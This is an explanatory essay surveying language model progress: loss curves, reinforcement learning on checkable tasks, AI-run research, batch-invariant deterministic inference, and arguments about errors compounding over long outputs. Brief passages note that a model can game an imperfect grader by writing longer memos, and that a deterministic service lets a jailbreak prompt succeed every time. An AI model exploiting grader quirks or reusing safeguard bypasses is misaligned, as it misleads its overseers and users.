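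Loss is a poor guide to particular abilities because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose that in a program of 1,000 tokens, one token determines whether the program works. If a model raises that token's probability from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only $\ln(90)/1000$, or 0.0045. Learning how OpenAI's programmers like to name their variables could reduce the loss by the same amount. This helps explain why small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability, and why a lower loss doesn't show which ability has improved. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about Pachocki's chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

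Loss also leaves out much of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), who now works at Anthropic, makes this point in his response to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement training that follows. Techkoll reports Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement training greatly increased models' abilities while hardly changing their loss.

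METR and the research organization Epoch AI combine many tests of ability into indexes, which show no acceleration to match the fall in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that uses a long chain of thought well may solve harder problems even if it is no better at predicting a single token.

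Optimists therefore can't rely on loss alone. Their best answer to LeCun is that general intelligence, as used here, means being able to do the tasks, so a system that solves new problems correctly has that ability even if it is said to "fool" people. Someone who thinks genuine intelligence requires more than doing the tasks can still object, and no loss value would settle that disagreement.

### Learning from checkable results

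The reinforcement training that Kaplan refers to works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with a test suite. A common version has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, for example eight. The sampler's randomness makes the attempts differ.
2. A checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
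3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's own reward. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. It adjusts the network's stored numbers to make the tokens of attempts with positive scores more likely and those of attempts with negative scores less likely.

If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar r$ the average, the adjustment follows the direction of

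$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log p(\text{attempt}_i)$$

where $\nabla \log p$ is the direction of change that makes an attempt more likely.

This procedure rewards right answers and does not compare the attempts with human writing, so a model gets the same reward for a successful method that no person has ever used as for one from a textbook. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model this way without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The model's success rate on a set of US competition problems, with a single attempt at each, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

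A model with such training started by learning to imitate text, but it has also learned which of its own outputs work.

Models improved faster after this training became common. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of abilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It found in a separate analysis that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Epoch AI couldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement, because developers began letting models write much longer reasoning at about the same time. One index, based on coding tasks that allow only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

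### Does reinforcement create new abilities?

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. This training can therefore help only if the model already succeeds sometimes, which has led to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Raschka believes that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

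Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. The models with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems. They concluded that the training had made good solutions more likely but had not added new ones, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

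For example, if the original model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the success rate to 80% will look like a new ability to someone who runs each model once, but not to someone who runs each 256 times.

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on a more varied set of problems. Their model learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues started with a model that could apply a set of invented text operations one at a time and rewarded it for combining two of them correctly. The model then solved some problems that required three or more. Training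 it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

These results are compatible. Reinforcement on a narrow set of problems may mostly improve what a model can already do, while longer or better-chosen training lets it build one skill on another. The difference between improving an old ability and creating a new one is also hard to draw for long tasks. Suppose a solution needs ten correct choices in a row. If the original model makes each with a probability of 1/10, it solves the problem about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems first makes each choice 95% likely, the model succeeds about 60% of the time. For most practical purposes, the training has created a new ability. The original model arguably had it already, but succeeded too rarely for anyone to use it.

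OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model that scored 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath, and describes the model as the product of work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### AI systems that do AI research

Research is a harder test than competition mathematics because the researcher has to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this skill, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It uses eight new, open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The tested model proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every test, runs them and reports the results. This keeps a model from scoring well merely because it can program.

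Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. If a model reaches the expert's score with half as much computing, its multiplier is two.

The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

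Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the models' final scores. One possible reason is that scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, so a model with a slightly better final score may have reached the expert's level much earlier. The multiplier is the more relevant measure of how far AI can stretch a limited supply of chips, but it would be misleading to say that the quality of the models' research doubles every three months.

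### Work that nobody can check automatically

*TasteVal* supplied the problems and scored every result. Models do less well when they have to judge which problems are worth pursuing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals and selected 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were clear. Human researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 92 pairs.

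In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched people in choosing broad directions but fell far behind in choosing specific approaches. The test would score a brilliant idea badly if nobody published it in 2026. Still, both studies support the objection that models improve most where a program can check their answers. If so, they may become superb mathematicians and programmers but remain mediocre at deciding what a company should do or what is wrong with an essay.

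Optimists reply that pretraining covers every subject people write about, so a better predictor should know more about essays as well as code. They also point out that developers are extending reinforcement learning to work that is harder for a program to check. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the researcher discusses a shift from rewards that a program can verify to "messy user utility".

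For such work, the reward has to come from people or from another model that grades the answers, and both make mistakes. If a grader slightly prefers longer legal memos, thousands of rounds of training will teach the model to write longer memos, whether or not they are better. Such errors make progress in these areas harder but not impossible, because developers can correct a grader when they notice its mistakes. Human professionals also learn from teachers and clients with imperfect judgment.

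### How long the trends can last

Recent measurements give little support to predictions that progress is about to stop. OpenAI's loss is falling faster than before, and the best models' multiplier in *TasteVal* is doubling faster. These trends are weaker evidence that general intelligence is near, because both measurements cover only skills that researchers know how to score, and neither trend has been accelerating for more than a year.

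Part of the recent speed of progress may also come from one-time changes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, there is no reason to expect reinforcement learning to double the pace again.

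Many optimists expect the next advance to come from AI systems that do AI research. More capable models would do more research, which would produce still more capable models. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labor has already made AI progress about twice as fast. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the claim that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Some useful methods may also work only in very large networks, so even a brilliant AI couldn't discover them through small experiments.

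This loop would not necessarily show that current architectures can reach general intelligence. AI researchers might find that transformers are enough, or they might replace transformers with another architecture. If they invented a network that kept learning after deployment, general intelligence could arrive sooner than the skeptics expect, and Sutton would still have been right that today's models lacked something essential.

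## Whether the randomness can be removed, and what that would achieve

Engineers can already make a language model give exactly the same output whenever it gets the same input, though this usually makes the model slower. Hydari and Iqbal explain that engineers must control both the sampler and the arithmetic that produces the scores. They can control the sampler by fixing its seed or setting the temperature to zero. The arithmetic needs a separate fix because its results can vary even when the program draws nothing at random.

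### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after every addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The next two fours disappear in the same way. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair again gives 1,000, but the second gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010:

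$$((1000+4)+4)+4 \to 1000 \qquad (1000+4)+(4+4) \to 1010$$

The exact answer is 1,012, so both are slightly wrong.

Real hardware usually keeps more digits while adding, but the order of addition can still change the total. Thinking Machines took four numbers between 0.0000000001 and 1, together with their negatives, and added all eight in 10,000 random orders. The total should always be zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

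### Why the order changes

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many additions at once. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. A normal forward pass also contains no step that depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Thinking Machines found that the common explanation for varying answers, that the total depends on this timing, is mostly wrong.

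The order changes because a server runs many users' requests through the network together, in a batch, to avoid leaving much of its hardware idle. The size of the batch changes as requests arrive and finish.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a chip that has two processing units and must add four numbers for each request. If there is only one request, the software splits the sum to keep both units busy. One calculates a + b, the other calculates c + d, and the software combines the results. If there are four requests, both units already have enough work, so each takes whole requests and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. With the numbers above, a user would get 1,010 from a quiet server and 1,000 from a busy one.

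The content of other people's requests doesn't affect this sum, so no information leaks from one user to another. The server would also return exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests. But users can't control what others send, so the variation looks random to them.

Besides batch size, answers can vary when a server saves time by reusing stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. This reuse changes how many tokens the server processes at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that it alone could make answers diverge, even when requests were sent one at a time so that batches could not vary.

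### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. A change in the fifth decimal place cannot reverse the order of "Canberra" and "Sydney" if their scores are 2 and 1, but it can if they are 1.50001 and 1.50000.

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 992 must have split further at later points where the top tokens were almost equally likely.

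Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The model was therefore reliable on this point, although it was not deterministic.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how such differences spread. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for almost none between the first difference and the second. This comparison overstates the change in meaning, because one extra word shifts everything after it. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

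### Fixing the order

Thinking Machines solved this by rewriting the calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order, a property called batch invariance. In the example with two processing units, the software would always add in pairs, however many requests there were.

Attention was the hardest part to change, because it involves sums over all the text so far. Software often divides these sums into as many pieces as it needs to keep the processors busy. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a text of 1,000 tokens, for example, always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

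With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines had a smaller model write 1,000 short answers on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to optimize the deterministic code.

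Some loss of speed is difficult to avoid because a fixed method can't adapt to the batch size. The developers of SGLang, a rival to vLLM, adopted the approach the same month and announced it in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), they reduced the overhead to about 34%. Gond and colleagues measured a similar slowdown in SGLang, whose deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second.

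This approach also slows down requests that don't need it. If one user in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the server has to use the slower calculations for the whole batch.

### Checking the answer afterwards

Gond and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the server write quickly and correcting any differences later. Their system, LLM-42, works as follows for a request that needs a repeatable answer:

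1. The server writes a short run of tokens, such as 32, in the ordinary way, alongside whatever other requests it is handling.
2. It recalculates those tokens in a separate pass that always has the same size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens that match and sends them to the user.
4. At the first mismatch, it takes the recalculated token, discards the rest of the run and continues from there.

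The second pass takes little compute because the server already has a candidate token for every position and can check them all at once. Longer runs take less compute per token to check but waste more work after a mismatch. In one test, the server recalculated about 7% of tokens with runs of 32 tokens and 46% with runs of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short runs from several requests together.

In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer, the difference in speed was large:

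| | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SGLang, no repeatable answers | 931 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 415 |
| LLM-42 | 911 |

When every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 still processed more tokens per second than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, and was 6% slower in the eighth. But LLM-42 was a prototype that paused all requests during each check and couldn't reuse stored calculations from earlier prompts. Gond and colleagues report its speed for only one small model.

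The check shows only that a token is the one the fixed calculation gives. It can't detect a false statement, so it is much weaker than a proof checker's verification.

Zhao and colleagues keep the fast calculations and fix the batch size instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model writes. For a large Qwen model, one step of writing took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant calculations and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun also ties each request's random numbers to that request, so answers are also repeatable at temperatures above zero.

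### What vLLM and SGLang now offer

Both programs now have a deterministic mode, but neither mode works for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested recent versions by changing the batches, dividing long prompts into different pieces, comparing text the model was writing with the same text given as a prompt, and reusing stored calculations. They made 784 comparisons per model, each time checking whether two complete lists of token scores were identical to the last bit. The deterministic modes can use either FlashAttention 3 or Triton to compute attention.

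| | Identical for Llama 3.1 8B | Identical for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 282 of 784 | 78 of 784 |
| vLLM, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, deterministic, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |

Someone who needs a guarantee can't assume that a mode that works for one model will work for another. A user who tested only the Llama model with vLLM, for example, would conclude that the problem was solved. The test is strict, though, since two lists can differ in their last digits and still lead to the same token, and Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug.

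Qin and colleagues also built a program, Vosti, and used computer-checked methods to prove that its results do not depend on batches or stored calculations. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler works correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It wrote text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either program's ordinary modes.

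New code can easily reintroduce the problem, especially as AI agents now write some of the low-level programs that run on GPUs. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published AI-written programs to which batch invariance applies and found that 19 violated it. When the researchers gave AI agents an automatic check for batch invariance, the share of new programs that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the programs kept most of their speed.

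Even a working deterministic mode has limits. CoRun's guarantee, for example, holds only if the model, hardware, software and number of chips sharing the work stay the same. A customer who rents a closed model controls none of these, and depends on the provider to offer a deterministic mode and keep the old version of the model available.

### What repeatable answers are good for

Determinism makes debugging easier. Suppose a developer changes the instructions for a customer-service agent and 12 of 500 test answers change. If the model is deterministic and everything else is the same, the new instructions caused all 12 changes. Otherwise, some of the answers might have changed anyway.

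Removing the randomness would also help with the critics' objection about audits. An investigator could rerun a hospital's logged prompt and get the original answer, provided the hospital had kept the same model and setup. She could then remove one line from the patient's record and rerun the prompt, knowing that any change in the answer was not due to chance.

Researchers need repeatable results to compare models fairly. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Determinism would let others reproduce a score exactly, but it wouldn't show which of two setups gives the more representative score.

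Determinism is also useful in reinforcement training, where one program writes the model's attempts and another adjusts the model's stored numbers. Because of rounding, the two programs give the same tokens slightly different probabilities, so the model in effect learns from the attempts of a slightly different model. In a Thinking Machines experiment, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when both programs' calculations matched exactly, but also when a standard statistical method corrected for the mismatch, so determinism is not the only remedy. DeepSeek has built batch-invariant calculations into the software that trains its V4 model, according to Qin and colleagues.

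Removing the randomness doesn't make an answer more likely to be right, because a deterministic model also repeats its mistakes exactly. Qin and colleagues note that a program could meet their definition of determinism and still calculate the model's scores incorrectly.

The guarantee also applies only to identical inputs. If one customer writes "What is the capital of Australia?" and another adds "please", the model receives two different inputs. The scores it computes for them can differ by much more than a rounding error, which can change the answer. Most customers phrase their requests in their own words, so a company could run a deterministic model and still give two customers contradictory answers to the same question.

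### The case for keeping the variation

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that determinism can do harm. They accept that it is useful for debugging, checking software updates and reinforcement training, but object to making it the normal way to run and test models. Their reason is that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the others.

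Greedy decoding can miss an answer that the model would give in most samples. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and its probabilities for the first token are 40% for "Sydney", 30% for "Canberra" and 30% for "It's", which always leads to "It's Canberra". Greedy decoding outputs "Sydney" every time, although 60% of sampled answers would say Canberra. A majority vote over nine samples would be right about 73% of the time.

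The argument matters most for safety tests. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, a test that uses greedy decoding will usually miss it. Someone who samples 16 answers has about a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Determinism can also help an attacker, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will do so every time.

These arguments are sound, but Joshi and colleagues' supporting experiments are weak. Most of them compare one greedy answer with the result of many samples. In tests of language understanding, they compared the greedy answer with the majority vote of ten samples, and voting often improves accuracy by itself. For summaries, they generated eight and picked the best using the same measures they then used to score it. On reasoning problems, they counted a model as successful if any of its 16 attempts was right. One of those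 tests consists of yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would meet that standard more than 99.99% of the time.

It is also unclear how many of the results come from real runs. One graph is labelled a "placeholder" in its caption, and the caption of the main reasoning table mentions "simulated values". In another table, one model's rate of harmful answers is 3% with greedy decoding and 28% when a prompt counts as harmful if any of eight sampled answers is, but the caption says this pattern occurs "in our simulations".

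If the figures are real, stronger models do not consistently gain more or less from sampling than weaker ones. On a test of detecting sarcasm, voting improved Llama 2 13B by up to 18 percentage points and the newer, larger Llama 3 70B by about 10. On a test of telling positive reviews from negative ones, the gains were 15 and 5 points. But on summaries, picking the best of eight raised the share that met all the instructions from 48% to 64% for Llama 3, and only from 30% to 35% for Phi-2, a much smaller model.

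The larger problem is that Joshi and colleagues treat determinism and greedy decoding as the same thing. Their deterministic condition is always temperature zero, which they say corresponds to what Thinking Machines advocates. But batch-invariant calculations also work with a fixed-seed sampler. A developer can draw nine answers with nine different seeds, see how much they disagree and take a vote, and anyone with the same setup can repeat the procedure exactly. The developer loses only the variation from rounding, which is a poor guide to a model's uncertainty because it depends on how busy the server is.

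The warning about safety tests still applies to companies that use greedy decoding. If a service is deterministic and always takes the most likely token, a user who sends exactly the tested prompt will never see the harmful answer that the model would give 1% of the time with random sampling. But a slightly different prompt might make that answer the most likely one, so testers have good reason to draw many samples even from a model that customers will use only at temperature zero.

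## Whether errors multiply over long tasks

The best-known mathematical argument against language models takes one line. Yann LeCun presented it at a New York University seminar in September 2025, declaring that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", as the trade news site PPC Land reported. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that an answer never gets back in. An answer of $n$ tokens is then right only if every token stays inside:

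$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is right with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula also gives the length at which the chance of a correct answer falls to some level $s$:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{e}$$

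Halving $e$ therefore doubles the length a model can reach at the same success rate. The chance of success falls to one half after 69 tokens at an error rate of 1%, after 138 at 0.5%, and after 693 at 0.1%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. If a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, a short test will show a gain of less than one point, but the model can complete tasks ten times as long. The formula shows how low the error rate must be, about 1 in 14,000 for an even chance of getting 10,000 tokens right, but it doesn't by itself show that long answers are hopeless.

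The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and impossible to repair.

### Errors that cluster

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its questions and has a 2% error rate per token on the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per token, so LeCun's formula predicts that 37% of its 100-token answers will be right. In fact 57% will be, because the model gets all of the easy half right and 13% of the rest. For 1,000-token answers, the formula predicts that almost none will be right, but about half still will be.

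Models know some subjects better than others, so their errors cluster by subject to some extent. An average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of a long answer.

Dropping independence doesn't refute the argument completely, though. Whatever the dependence, the chance of a correct answer is exactly

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

where $e_t$ is the chance of leaving the set at token $t$, given that the answer has been right so far. If these chances never fall below some fixed minimum, the product still shrinks exponentially.

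### Tokens that matter more than others

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry almost no risk. After "The capital of", the grammar and the topic leave few sensible options. The risk lies mainly in "key tokens", such as factual claims and logical connections, which depend on knowledge or on text much earlier in the passage. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens, their model is

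$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Everything then depends on how fast $k$ grows. The table assumes an error rate of 1% for key tokens and zero for the others.

| Tokens in the answer | Every token is key | One in ten is key | Key tokens grow as the square root of length | Never more than ten key tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
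| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 90% |

If one token in ten is key, the decay is still exponential, but ten times slower. It stops being exponential only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that even a book-length argument may involve a limited number of critical decisions. *What is wrong with perplexity for long-context language modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the main measurement they cite, that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. That is a fixed share, so it fits the less favorable "one in ten" column better.

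The other tokens must also become almost error-free. Even if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong, a million of them would all be right only about 0.005% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark, so their curves illustrate an argument and are not fitted to data.

### Recovering from errors

The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three. A model that writes a chain of thought can make an arithmetic mistake, flag the total as suspect, and redo the sum. An agent can run a program, read the error message, and fix the bug.

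Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. The simplest version has a chance $e$ of going off track at each step and a chance $r$ of getting back on. Starting on track, the chance of being on track after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

With no recovery ($r = 0$), this reduces to LeCun's formula. But with an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, the chance settles at 10/11, or about 91%, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million. If recovery is only as likely as error, it settles at 50%.

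This is the chance that the model is on track at the end, even if it made mistakes along the way. That is usually all that matters for a math problem, but some errors can't be undone, such as when an agent emails a customer's records to the wrong person. If one error in twenty is permanent, the rate of permanent errors is 0.05% per step. The chance of avoiding them all is then 95% over 100 steps, 61% over 1,000 and less than 1% over 10,000. So on tasks where some errors are permanent, recovering from the others slows the exponential decay but doesn't stop it.

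A verifier can catch errors before they spread. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyze a system that checks each step, keeps the first attempt that passes, and gives up if $R$ attempts in a row fail the check. If the check rejects an attempt with probability at most $\rho$, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted steps are wrong, the chance of completing all $N$ steps correctly is at least

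$$\left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N$$

In their example, the check rejects half of all attempts, the system allows 12 attempts per step, and 1 in 5,000 accepted steps is wrong. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly is then at least 95.6%, and the system needs fewer than 200 attempts on average.

More retries shrink $\rho^R$ but don't change $\alpha$, so the compounding formula still applies, with the verifier's mistakes in place of the model's. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong and nothing later repairs them, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, however many retries the system allows.

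Language models can produce very long, correct outputs when their work is checked very well. A small model solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi with voting on every move, and a proof checker accepted the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote about open-source libraries. Although LeCun could reply that adding a verifier is a major redesign, these systems still generate text one token at a time, which is what he said dooms them.

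### Whether next-token training teaches planning

LeCun's formula assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well but sometimes makes errors when generating text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, raise the separate problem that training by next-token prediction may fail to teach the model the task at all.

The example is a simple map on which several paths lead outward from a central point and never meet again. One path might run A–B–C–D and another A–E–F–G. The network gets a shuffled list of the connections and must write the path from A to G, which is A, E, F, G. An easy method is to start at G and work backwards, since only F leads to G, only E to F, and only A to E.

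During ordinary training, however, the network receives the correct answer so far before it predicts each token. Once it has "A, E", it can predict F by finding the connection that starts at E, without using the goal. This shortcut works for every token after the choice between B and E, so only that choice could teach the network to look ahead, and looking ahead is hard to learn from a single token. On a new map, the network must guess its first step, and if it guesses B, it will follow the wrong path to D with high confidence.

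Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. A transformer and Mamba, a network of a different design, both failed the task on new maps of the same kind. Training a network to predict several future tokens without giving it the earlier part of the answer solved the problem in some settings.

If a network hasn't learned to plan, detecting its errors is not enough. A verifier could reject path D and make the network try again, which works when there are two paths. But if there were ten such choices in a row, with five options each, guessing would produce the right sequence only about once in ten million attempts.

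The experiment doesn't show that next-token predictors in general cannot plan, because its networks had to write the path immediately. A model with a chain of thought could first trace the path backwards from G, and each step would then be a simple lookup. Reinforcement training also rewards the whole answer, without revealing parts of it along the way. The objection is therefore strongest against a model that is trained only on next-token prediction and answers at once.

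### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as evidence that reasoning models do not really reason. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily harder. On puzzles of medium difficulty, models that wrote a chain of thought did better than models that didn't. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, hardly helped.

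A sudden collapse is what LeCun's formula predicts for this puzzle, because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With an error rate of 0.1% per move and no recovery, the chances are:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A model with the same small error rate per move can seem to have mastered the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but not with twelve, because twelve disks require many more moves. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the models knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then failed to carry it out.

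The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. The first of its two main objections was that the full list of moves for the larger Hanoi puzzles would not fit within the output limit. At ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, and Apple's limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves, they could write one.

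The second objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river. No one may be left with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too. If the boat holds only three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple had included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure.

Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained mistakes, but the objection about River Crossing is correct. Neither objection explains all the results. A solution for ten disks needs only about 10,000 tokens, and the models already did badly at that size. They also failed on small River Crossing puzzles that do have solutions. Those solutions are short, so small errors multiplying over many moves can't be the main cause of those failures.

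In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason for the difference. To see whether a block in a stack can move, a model needs to check only what is on top of that block, but in River Crossing it must check everyone on both banks before every move. The researchers tested only very small networks, so their scores are weak evidence about leading models. But the distinction fits Apple's results, which probably mix failures of planning with failures of execution.

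### Long sums and earlier mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that needs no planning. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it is given one word, and it must look up the number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models they tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, got the first turn right nearly every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting the first 15 totals all right. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

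Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the risk of error was not constant. Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the models' continuing a pattern of mistakes. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

Both length and earlier mistakes lowered accuracy. Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Length barely affected the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, but earlier mistakes still misled them. A network that learned to continue text may treat a history full of errors as text in which another error is likely. In this case, the dependence between errors makes reliability worse than LeCun's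 formula predicts, because a model that has made a mistake becomes less likely to get the next steps right.

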